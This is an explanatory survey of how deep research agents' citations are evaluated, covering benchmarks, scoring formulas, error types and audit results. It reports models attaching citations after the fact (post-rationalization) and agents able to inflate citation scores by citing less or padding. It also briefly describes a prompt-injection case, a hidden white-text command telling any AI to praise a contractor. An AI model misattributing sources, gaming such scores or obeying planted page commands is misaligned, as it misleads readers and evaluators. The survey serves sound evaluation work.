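# Evaluating citation faithfulness and robustness to misleading sources in deep research agents

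## What research agents cite and how their evidence can fail

A deep research agent is a system built on a large language model that searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes an answer or report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer such systems, and *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from nine of them. Citations let a reader check a report without repeating the research, but only if the cited page contains what the report attributes to it and the page is correct. Researchers test both conditions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare systems.

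### One run, from question to report

In an invented example, a user asks whether the repair of the Tarn Street footbridge stayed within budget and when the bridge reopened. Four documents on the web are relevant. Council minutes from 2019 set the budget at £4.0 million. An audit report from 2022 puts the final cost at £4.6 million. A local newspaper gives the reopening date as 12 May 2021. A well-written trade magazine article wrongly reports that the repair finished £200,000 under budget.

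The agent first plans by breaking the request into smaller questions about the budget, the final cost and the date. Then it searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal set-up in which the agent has two tools. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of page titles, web addresses and short snippets. The fetch tool takes an address and returns the text of the page.

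The difference between a snippet and the full page matters because a snippet can look like an answer. "Footbridge repair comes in under budget" fits easily into a snippet, but the agent has to open an audit report to find the £4.6 million. Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets as an error, which they call "surface-level skimming", and also list neglect of contradictions between sources. The agent cannot open some pages because they no longer exist or the site blocks automated visitors.

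The agent takes notes as it reads. *DAGent* (2026), for example, instructs the agent to keep a running "fact sheet" of figures and dates with their sources, to review it before writing, and to search again wherever the evidence is weak. Finally, the agent writes the report and adds citations to the sentences that rely on a source, usually as links or numbers that lead to links.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) formalizes this loop. Before step $t$, the agent has a state $s_{t-1}$, which holds the plan, the evidence and the notes so far. It selects an action $a_t=\pi(s_{t-1})$, which is to plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. The action yields an output $o_t$, and the state becomes $s_t=U(s_{t-1},a_t,o_t)$. After the last step $T$, the agent generates the report, $r=G(s_T)$. The web pages reach the report only through $s_T$, so if the state keeps only a note about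 the audit, and the note lacks the figure or the address, the writing step cannot recover the missing detail.

Many systems split the work among several agents, which adds more places to lose things. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems in which a searcher condenses the retrieved pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They compare the result to a game of telephone. Their four types of error all fit one sentence about the bridge, "the repair ran 15 percent over budget":

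- If nothing that the agent received supports the sentence, it is a hallucination.
- If the support came from a note without a source, the error is "uncited input reliance".
- If the note had sources but the sentence carries no citation, it is an "uncited output".
- If the sentence cites only the audit, although the £4.0 million came from the minutes, it has "insufficient citations".

### Four questions about one citation

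"Well sourced" can mean that the cited page exists, that it supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the source is reliable. A source is reliable if its publisher's methods or record give good reason to trust it in general. A sentence can meet some of these standards and fail others, as these variations on the bridge report show.

| Claim and citation | Page exists | Page supports claim | Claim true | Source reliable |
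|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened 12 May 2021; a newspaper address that never existed | No | No | Yes | No source to judge |
| Reopened 12 May 2021; the audit report, which covers only money | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reopened 21 May 2021; a careful newspaper's notice with two digits swapped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost £4.6 million; an anonymous forum post with that figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
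| Finished under budget; the trade magazine's false article | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Checking that a cited page exists is usually easy, but a link can fail for several reasons. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts failed links using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classes a link as stale if the archive holds a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and as hallucinated otherwise. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies this test only when the server explicitly reports that the page does not exist, and labels unclear cases "unknown". This rule is safer because it avoids counting a live page as invented when the page blocks robots and the archive never copied it. Even under this rule, a missing copy makes invention only likely, since the archive is incomplete.

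*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, provides a real counterpart to the invented newspaper address. One report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited an address that the Wayback Machine had no record of, so a reader who followed the link would have reason to doubt the correct figure.

Support is harder to judge, because a page can be on the right subject and still not contain the claim. Wu and colleagues describe a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine. It gave operating temperatures for one machine, the spinning cone column, but cited a study of a different process, GoLo, with different operating conditions. Both processes remove alcohol from wine, so a hurried reader would probably accept the citation. In another case from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, the source contradicts the claim. A report gave February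 2024 as the date the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon. It cited the authority's own case page, a real and highly reliable source for the date, but the timetable there gives 3 November.

Citation faithfulness, the second question, is whether the cited source supports the claim attached to it, even if the source is wrong. Factual correctness, the third, is whether the claim is true, whatever the report cites for it. In the magazine row of the table, the source fully supports a false claim, so a reader who checks the citation will find that support and be misled.

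The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates working links, relevant pages and supported claims, but reports the share of supported claims as "factual accuracy". Its check compares each claim only with the cited page, so the false magazine claim would pass, while the true reopening date would fail if the report cited the audit for it.

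*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses "citation faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean that the source supports the statement and also influenced the model in producing it. A model may instead write an answer it knows from training and then attach a passage that happens to match, which the paper calls post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters copied four words of the model's own answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then ran the question again. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a fourth set drawn from the web. The model worked from five passages that the experimenters had retrieved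 for it, so the figures may not carry over to a full research agent, but they do show that a citation is weak evidence of how an answer came about. The wider sense of faithfulness, which requires only support, is more practical because anyone can check it with just the claim and the page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this wider sense.

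### False pages and hidden instructions

An attacker can hide a command in a web page, for instance by using white text on a white background to tell any AI system to praise the bridge's contractor. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A misleading source looks ordinary or credible and states something false, as the trade magazine does, but it contains no commands. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection from their tests and plant only false content.

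The two problems need different defences. An agent could in principle resist every hidden command by treating text from web pages as data and never as orders. No such rule helps against the magazine article, because the agent's job is to take in claims from pages, and it can discover that this claim is false only by comparing it with the minutes and the audit. Banning the article from the report would not help either. The sentence "A trade magazine reported a saving, but the audit shows an overrun" cites the false article, and it is better than a sentence that omits the conflict. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a report as misled only when it endorses the false conclusion, not when it mentions or refutes it.

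Answer recovery means reaching the correct answer although a misleading source is present. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants one false document among true records, measures this. Later correction means dropping a false conclusion that the agent adopted earlier in the same run. Either can occur without the other. If the agent opens the audit first and never gives the magazine any weight, it recovers the answer and has nothing to correct. Suppose instead that it copies "under budget" into its fact sheet, then finds a list of invoices that had already reached £4.1 million some months before the work ended. If it strikes out the false conclusion and reports a final cost of £4.1 million, it has made a later correction, but its answer is still wrong because that total excludes later costs.

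The invoices refute the false claim without establishing the true one. *DRNOISE* formalizes this distinction: records that single out the right answer always rule out the false one, but records can rule out the false answer without singling out the right one. It also distinguishes finding a refutation from acting on it, since an agent may have the invoices in its notes and still write "under budget". The final answer is enough to show whether the agent recovered, but an evaluator needs the log of the run to tell whether it corrected itself.

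### Judging support, claim by claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (December 2021), defined when a source supports a statement, and later work built on that definition. Under its framework, "Attributable to Identified Sources", a statement *s* is attributable to a source text *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The framework allows simple arithmetic across several passages, so "according to the minutes and the audit, the Tarn Street repair ran 15 percent over budget" passes even though neither document contains the number 15.

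The test applies only to statements that a listener can interpret alone. "It ran 15 percent over" has to become a full sentence about the repair and its budget before anyone can judge it. This is why the test is applied to claims, which are single checkable statements taken from a report, with pronouns replaced and missing context added. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are true. They took the source as given and left its quality to other measures, so "according to the trade magazine, the repair finished under budget" also passes.

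At first, people judged whether citations supported the statements they were attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had human raters examine the search products then available, and they found that citations fully supported 58.7 percent of the statements from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Such audits are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It was the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically, using a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A model or person that checks citations in this way is called a verifier. Gao and colleagues define a verifier as taking a claim and a passage and returning 1 if the passage supports the claim and 0 if it does not.

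ALCE used question sets with known answers and passages of about a hundred words. Benchmarks for whole research reports followed, beginning with *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Most tasks of that kind have no correct report to compare with. The obvious substitute is to have a strong language model mark the report out of ten using a scoring guide. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and their marks agreed with human judgments less than 60 percent of the time. After giving a favourable overall assessment, the judges seldom examined the details, and they missed errors. *LiveResearchBench* therefore gave them narrower tasks, such as answering yes or no to each item on a checklist or checking one statement against one web page.

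Another reason to check citations claim by claim is that a report with forty claims may cite thirty pages, and its sources may support some claims but not others.

A judge can also check whether claims are true if it is allowed to look beyond the cited pages. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has a model search for outside evidence and mark each statement right, wrong or unknown, regardless of what the report cites for it. Wu and colleagues ask their verifier for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The verifier may use everything it has found to judge the fact, but only the pages the report cited to judge the citation, so a good source found afterwards cannot repair a bad citation. Their instructions also forbid treating a lack of support, or a page that failed to open, as proof that a claim is false. A verifier that follows these rules would mark the reopening date cited to the audit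 as unsupported, but would also mark it as true once it had found the newspaper notice.

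## How a benchmark checks a claim against its cited source

Benchmarks that check citations follow similar steps. A program splits the report into claims, pairs each claim with the web address it cites, removes duplicates and fetches the pages. A verifier then judges whether each page supports its claim, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. *DeepResearch Bench* follows these steps in a part called FACT ("Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness"). Later benchmarks change some of these steps, which can move a score by tens of points.

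### The tasks and the two scores of DeepResearch Bench

To find out what people want researched, Du and colleagues collected 96,147 queries that users sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, and sorted them into 22 subjects. Specialists with a doctorate or at least five years' experience then wrote 100 tasks with roughly the same mix of subjects, half in Chinese and half in English.

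The benchmark gives each agent two separate sets of scores. RACE, the part that measures report quality, covers comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the report follows the instructions. For each task a judge model sets the weights of these four dimensions, writes detailed criteria under each, and marks the report side by side with a reference report on the same task. If $S(R)$ is the weighted mark of a report $R$, the final score is

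$$S_{\text{final}}(R)=\frac{S(R)}{S(R)+S(R_{\text{ref}})}.$$

A score of 50 out of 100 therefore means the report is as good as the reference. The best agent in the original test, Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, scored 48.88. The reference reports came from the same product, so we would expect a score near 50. RACE's scores matched human experts' judgments of which of two reports was better in 71 percent of cases, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

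RACE cannot detect a bad citation, because a model strips out every link, citation mark and reference list before the judge sees the report. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports only RACE scores on the benchmark for agents built on Kimi K3 (48.4), GPT-5.6-luna (48.8) and Opus 4.8 (45.5), and these scores would be the same if every link in the reports were broken. Scores from different years may also come from different judges. In April 2026 Du and colleagues said they were preparing to replace their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google planned to retire it in June.

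### From report to verdict

FACT uses a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split the report into claims and judge whether the cited sources support them. Two competent splitters can produce quite different lists of claims from the same report. For *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people divide two reports by hand. They found 728 claims, or 7.2 per paragraph. GPT-5-mini extracted only 5.2 to 5.5 per paragraph, yet its claims covered over 90 percent of the content of the human list, so it must often have merged claims that people kept apart. Merging changes the score. Suppose a report on the Tarn Street footbridge cites the audit for the sentence "the repair cost £4.6 million and the bridge reopened on 12 May 2021". As one claim, the sentence fails because the audit covers only money, but if it is split in two, the claim about the cost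 passes and only the claim about the date fails.

A splitter can also drop a qualifier. From "a trade magazine reported a saving, but the audit shows an overrun", it might extract "the repair produced a saving" and attach the magazine's URL. The magazine supports that claim, so the verifier passes it, even though it is false and the report never made it.

A claim is easy to pair with its URL when the link directly follows the sentence, but a link at the end of a paragraph might cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Citation formats also differ, so Du and colleagues rewrote the output of the ordinary search-equipped models they tested, placing numbered marks after the relevant sentences and a reference list at the end. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose tasks include images, instead instructs the agent to cite immediately after each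 factual claim and to give each number exactly one URL. This makes pairing more reliable, but ordinary users seldom give such instructions, and the agent may cite less neatly without them.

Removing duplicates stops a report from earning credit three times for a fact it repeats in the summary, the body and the conclusion. FACT merges statements only if they cite the same URL and describe exactly the same fact. If a report cites two newspapers for the reopening date, FACT keeps both pairs. It also keeps both if the report cites one article under two URLs, which makes less sense because the source is the same.

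FACT fetches the pages with Jina Reader, a service that converts web pages into plain text. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public search and research systems, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same service and got errors for roughly 15 percent of addresses because the pages were missing or behind paywalls. They excluded these sources, reasoning that users probably could not open them either. A page that does load can still differ from what the agent read. One copy of the DeepResearch Bench code, *deep research bench*, includes a warning that Jina's text may not match what a company's own scraper retrieves, and that users should therefore treat FACT results with caution. The page may also change after the agent's visit. If the council replaces its minutes with a corrected version, the verifier will compare the claim with a document the agent never saw. Saving each page during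 the run would solve this, but evaluators can do so only if they control the agent's fetch tool, which they usually don't with commercial products.

Finally, the verifier compares the claim with the text and answers "support" or "not support". It has to allow some inference. Han and colleagues accept a source that gives an efficiency of 46.2 percent as support for "above 45 percent", but otherwise require the source to contain the core facts clearly and directly. Qualifiers are harder to check. If the newspaper wrote that the bridge reopened to pedestrians on 12 May, and the report drops "to pedestrians", a verifier that checks only the date will pass the claim, even though it could lead cyclists to think the bridge is open to them.

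Reading long pages in full is expensive. In one setting, Han and colleagues gave the verifier only the two most relevant passages of each page, each about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims, but it also lowered the verifier's F1 score, which measures its agreement with human labels, from 91.6 to 87.3. When the selection misses the right passage, the verifier cannot determine whether the fact is elsewhere on the page or absent from it.

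### How the denominator changes the score

FACT reports an agent's citation accuracy and its average effective citations per task. For a task $t$, let $N_{u,t}$ be the number of unique claim-address pairs and $N_{s,t}$ the number that the verifier judged supported. Citation accuracy for the task is $A_t=N_{s,t}/N_{u,t}$, or 0 if the report has no pairs to check. The agent's citation accuracy is the unweighted average of $A_t$ over all tasks. Its average effective citations per task is the total of $N_{s,t}$ divided by the number of tasks.

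FACT gives every task equal weight, so a short report counts as much as a long one. Suppose an agent gets 2 of 2 citations right on one task and 50 of 100 on another. FACT gives it 75 percent, the average of 100 and 50. Pooling all the citations would give 52 out of 102, or 51 percent. A report with no citations scores 0, so adding a single correct citation would raise its score to 100 percent.

The formulas have no term for a page that fails to load, so the evaluator must decide how to count it. In a hypothetical report with 20 claims, 15 have one citation each and the other five have none. Two of the cited pages fail to load, and 10 of the other 13 support their claims. Citation accuracy is 10/13, or 77 percent, if the evaluator excludes the dead links, and 10/15, or 67 percent, if the evaluator counts them as failures. The share of all claims with a confirmed citation is 10/20, or 50 percent.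 A careless writer could report any of these three figures as "citation accuracy".

Dropping dead links avoids penalizing an agent that may have read a page that later disappeared, or one that blocks the evaluator's reader but not the agent's. But it also lets invented addresses go unpenalized. If the agent had attached invented addresses to its three unsupported claims, those claims would have been dropped too, and its accuracy would have risen from 77 to 100 percent. Counting dead links as failures removes that incentive but penalizes some honest citations. Huang and colleagues compromise in TRACE, their citation-checking module, by giving an unreachable source a support score of at least 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that minimum, the example report would average (10 + 2 × 0.18)/15, or 69 percent. The safest course is to publish the number of failed pages separately, so that readers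 can calculate the score either way.

An agent can also raise its accuracy by citing less. The table shows how three changes affect the invented report, none of which alters its 20 original claims.

| Version of the report | Dead links dropped | Dead links count as failures | Share of all claims with confirmed support | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10/13 (77%) | 10/15 (67%) | 10/20 (50%) | 10 |
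| Deletes the 3 unsupporting citations, keeps the claims | 10/10 (100%) | 10/12 (83%) | 10/20 (50%) | 10 |
| Cites only its 5 safest claims | 5/5 (100%) | 5/5 (100%) | 5/20 (25%) | 5 |
| Adds 10 easy claims with good citations | 20/23 (87%) | 20/25 (80%) | 20/30 (67%) | 20 |

Deleting bad citations helps readers slightly, because they are no longer sent to the wrong source, but the claims are no better supported. Citing only the five safest claims makes the report harder to check and still gives it a perfect accuracy score. The count of effective citations would show that problem, but padding doubles the count, as the last row shows. Even the share of all claims rises with padding.

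The two FACT measures can diverge widely. In the original test, run in April and May 2025 on models that now have successors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, 94.0 percent, with 9.8 effective citations per task. Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had 81.4 percent accuracy and 111.2 effective citations per task. Neither measure counts claims that had no citation, because FACT never extracts them.

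In the extreme case, a system can get high citation scores by copying its source. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but it covered too little of the correct answers. They therefore scored correctness and fluency alongside citations.

### Several sources for one claim

FACT judges each claim-source pair separately, so it can wrongly reject a claim that needs two sources. For example, "The repair ran 15 percent over budget" follows from the minutes and the audit together, but neither supports it alone, so a strict verifier would reject both pairs.

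The older benchmark ALCE handled this case by joining the sources. Let $\phi(p,s)$ be the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, on whether text $p$ supports statement $s$, and let $C_i$ be the set of passages that statement $s_i$ cites. Gao and colleagues define the citation recall of the statement as

$$\text{Recall}_i=1 \iff C_i\neq\varnothing \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),s_i)=1,$$

where $\text{concat}$ places the passages one after another. The score for an answer is the average over its statements. A statement without a citation gets 0, so recall for the invented report would be the 50 percent figure.

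Precision asks of each citation whether it was any use. A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the others manage without it:

$$\phi(c_{i,j},s_i)=0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i\setminus\{c_{i,j}\}),s_i)=1.$$

A citation's precision is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision score is the average over all citations.

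Suppose the sentence about the 15 percent overrun cites the minutes, the audit and the newspaper, which gives only the reopening date. Recall is 1 because the three texts together support the sentence. The minutes and the audit are both relevant, because only the minutes give the budget and only the audit gives the cost. The newspaper is irrelevant because it does not support the sentence alone, and the other two sources support it without the newspaper. ALCE therefore gives the sentence a precision of 2/3, whereas checking each source against the sentence separately gives 0/3.

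The precision rule overlooks partial support, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a sentence might give both the bridge's final cost and its reopening date, and cite both the newspaper and a full history of the bridge. The newspaper confirms only half of the sentence and the history supports all of it, so ALCE marks the newspaper as irrelevant.

Joining sources was practical in ALCE because its passages were short and a statement could cite at most three. Whole web pages are far longer, so a verifier that reads several at once can more easily overlook the relevant lines. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes later changes to other parts of the method. Some researchers proposed replacing ALCE's specialized entailment model with general language models, and a successor called ALiiCE scores each claim in a sentence instead of the whole sentence.

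### Every statement against every source

When a citation fails, FACT does not reveal whether the agent had no evidence or merely linked the wrong page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues can tell the two apart, because they check each statement against all the sources that the report lists, including those it does not cite for that statement. They record the results in two tables of zeros and ones. In the citation matrix, $C_{ij}=1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the factual-support matrix, $F_{ij}=1$ if source $j$ supports statement $i$, cited or not. Two measures come from comparing the matrices:

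$$\text{Citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}},\qquad \text{Citation thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}.$$

Accuracy is the share of a report's citations that are correct, meaning the cited source supports the statement. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the report made. In the worked example in *DeepTRACE*, an answer has seven statements and five sources. It makes seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten possible pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

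A row of $F$ with no 1s represents a statement that none of the listed sources supports. The share of unsupported statements is the fraction of statements relevant to the question that have such a row, which is 1 in 6 in the example. A column of $C$ with no 1s represents a listed source that no statement cites. Such sources can make a report look better researched than it is.

If a report on a bridge cites a newspaper for the cost, but the source that supports the figure is an audit elsewhere in its source list, citation accuracy drops, but the statement does not count as unsupported. The agent only needs to cite the audit instead. If no listed source gives the cost, the agent needs to do more research or remove the claim.

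Thoroughness scores need careful interpretation because they penalize a report for leaving out redundant citations. If five newspapers all give the reopening date and the report cites one, it gets credit for one citation out of five, although most readers would be content with one. Source necessity measures redundancy among the listed sources by dividing the smallest number that could support every supported statement by the total number listed. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues seem to compute it incorrectly. Finding the smallest such set is a set-cover problem, but their paper describes a method for a different problem, minimum vertex cover. When two sources each support the same two statements, one source is enough, but the smallest vertex cover has two members.

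Like FACT, the support matrix treats sources one at a time, so the 15 percent overrun would appear as an empty row. The method also requires 1,000 judgments for a report with 50 statements and 20 sources, compared with 50 if each statement has one citation and the evaluator checks only those citations. People can check only a sample of these verdicts, and in a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues caution that they do not treat the verifier's output as ground truth.

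### Claims without a citation

Writers rarely repeat a citation each time they return to a fact. If the bridge report cites the minutes for the budget and the audit for the cost, its conclusion may simply read "the overrun was 15 percent". FACT ignores that sentence, and ALCE would score it 0. Han and colleagues instead look for the evidence on which it depends. Their verifier sorts every claim into one of six types:

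- A: the claim has its own citation.
- B: its support appears elsewhere in the same section.
- C: its support appears in a previous section.
- D: it recaps the report's structure or contents.
- E: it needs no citation.
- F: it should have a source, but none is identifiable.

Only types A to C go on to verification. For a sentence $s_i$, a language model identifies the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences on which it depends, and the sentence inherits their citations:

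$$V(s_i)=C(s_i)\cup\bigcup_{k\in R(s_i)}C(s_k).$$

Here $C(s_i)$ is the set of sources the sentence cites. The sentence about the overrun would inherit both the minutes and the audit. When the model traced citations for 131 claims of types B and C, their overlap with the correct ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Collecting every citation in a wide window around the claim found up to 93 percent of the right ones, but also many irrelevant ones. Sorting claims into types is even harder, with GPT-5-mini's F1 score below 70.

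The verdicts are "supported", "not supported" and "error", the last for pages that fail to load. Han and colleagues then calculate, among other measures,

$$\text{Claim factuality}=\frac{\text{supported claims of types A–C}}{\text{all claims of types A–C}},\qquad \text{Evidence coverage}=\frac{\text{claims of types A–C}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

The "claim factuality" metric measures citation faithfulness, extended to inherited citations. Its name is misleading because the verifier checks claims only against the report's own sources. Evidence coverage is the share of claims that have a source to check, whether or not the source supports them.

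Suppose that two of the five uncited claims in the invented report inherit citations that support them, one is a recap, and two have no identifiable source. Claim factuality is then 12/17, or 71 percent, with dead links counted as failures. Evidence coverage is 17/20, or 85 percent, but only 12 of the 20 claims, or 60 percent, have confirmed support. The two claims without a source lower coverage but do not affect factuality, so an agent could still improve its factuality score by leaving doubtful claims unsourced. The benchmark also gives one point for every 15 supported claims or part of 15, up to ten points, so a report can gain points by adding supported claims until it has 136.

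A claim with no source anywhere in the report cannot inherit a citation. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on academic survey topics, has separate procedures for statements with and without citations, and *DeepResearchEval* searches for new evidence on both kinds. *DeepFact* (2026) argues that checking claims only against their cited sources is not enough, because claims synthesized from several documents often carry no explicit citation, and a source that supports a claim may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Both are good reasons to look further, but an outside search tests whether a claim is true rather than whether the report's citations support it. For example, a search might confirm that the bridge reopened on 12 May, but the report would still give readers no source for that date.

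### Partial support

Many real verdicts fall between yes and no. A newspaper that confirms the date but restricts the reopening to pedestrians supports most of "the bridge reopened on 12 May 2021". With a "partial" verdict, the score depends on how much a partial counts. Let $S$ be the number of fully supported pairs, $P$ the number of partly supported ones, $N$ the number of pairs checked, and $\lambda$ the credit for a partial:

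$$\text{Accuracy}_\lambda=\frac{S+\lambda P}{N}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 10 supporting pages in the invented report support their claims only in part. With no credit for partial support, accuracy among the 13 pages that loaded is 6/13, or 46 percent. With half credit it is 8/13, or 62 percent, and with full credit it is 77 percent again. A verifier that can answer only yes or no in effect sets $\lambda$ to 0 or 1 for each partial case, and these choices aren't visible in the final score.

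Huang and colleagues go further and let support vary continuously between 0 and 1. TRACE combines four measures of textual evidence:

- Consistency is the average support score, weighted by each claim's relevance, times one minus the share of sources that the benchmark prohibits.
- Coverage is the share of the report's key claims that have support, with partial credit.
- Fidelity is low if the report invents content, reverses cause and effect, or reasons unsoundly from its sources.
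- Diversity is higher when the citations spread over several websites, especially authoritative ones.

The starting weights are 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent, but they shift with the task and the results. If a report has at least three key claims and coverage below 0.4, the formula adds 0.8 to the logarithm of coverage's weight before rescaling all four weights to sum to 100 percent. With no other adjustment, coverage then rises from 25 to about 43 percent of the total. Poor coverage therefore lowers the score more than it would under a fixed weight, and two reports on the same task can have the same measure weighted differently. The four measures make up 60 percent of the TRACE score. The other 40 percent is a pass or fail on whether the report correctly describes the images in the task, so an agent with flawless citations can lose 40 points by misreading a chart.

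A graded score gives more information than a yes or no, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.7 what is missing. It could be the day of the month or the words "to pedestrians", and the second omission matters more to a cyclist. Splitting the claim further sometimes helps. "Reopened on 12 May 2021 at a cost of £4.6 million" splits into a date and a cost, each of which a page either contains or does not. An omitted qualifier is harder to isolate because the report has no words for the splitter to extract, so the verifier has to notice the restriction in the source.

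## How often citations fail and where the errors arise

Audits published in 2026 show that deep research agents usually cite real pages on the right subject, but many of those pages don't contain what the agents' reports attribute to them. Estimates of this failure rate range from about one in ten citations to more than four in five, partly because the agents differ and partly because the auditors count failures differently.

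### Working links and unsupported claims

In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared 14 language models by using each to run a web-searching agent. Their questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of questions with short, hard-to-find answers. They used a program to pair each sentence of a report with its links, then applied three yes-or-no checks: whether the page loads, whether it covers the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. These are the pass rates for seven of the 11 proprietary models.

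| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All 11 models had more than 94 percent working links and more than 80 percent relevant pages, but support for the cited claims ranged from 39 to 77 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, so newer versions were not always better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The three open-weight models in the test often failed earlier, producing a report with citations in only 17 to 40 percent of runs.

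The scoring rules may explain why some claims are counted as unsupported. The program assigns a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. The verifier also marks uncertain cases as unsupported, and it checks each source separately, so a claim that needs two sources together fails against both.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a similar range, with citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent across the public systems they audited. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported higher figures of 81 and 94 percent for two systems, but they used a different verifier and different rules for pairing claims with links.

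Onweller and colleagues describe a pool of 130 questions, but each model probably answered only about 30. Every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, and Haiku 4.5's rate of 83.3 percent would be 108.3 successful runs out of 130, which is not a whole number. With so few questions, a gap of a few points between two models means little.

### What happens when an agent searches more

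The same team then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) for two models. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues summarize this as an average drop of about 42 percent, by which they mean percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, which average 42.0. GPT-5.4 lost 79 percent of its initial support and Opus 4.6 lost 28 percent, an average of 53 percent. The two models differ too much for either average to describe them well. The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent throughout.

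The proposed explanation is information overload, meaning that the model mixes up which fact came from which source as it has to combine more passages. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against the alternatives.

Another possible explanation is that the claims themselves change. With two tool calls, an agent can read at most one page, and it tends to report a few facts from what it found. With 150, it can write a longer report that compares sources. Comparisons are harder to support, and a verifier that reads one source at a time will reject them. The share of supported claims could then fall even if the agent read every page as carefully as before. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could fix in advance the facts that the agent must report, vary only the amount of searching, and check each claim against all its sources together.

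The samples at low depths may also be tiny. The paper does not give the number of claims at each depth, but 78.6 percent matches 11 out of 14, and 80.0 percent matches 4 out of 5. If the samples were that small, GPT-5.4's fall would still be far too large to be chance, but Opus 4.6's might not be. GPT-5.4's decline is also oddly uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150, though overload should have been building up throughout.

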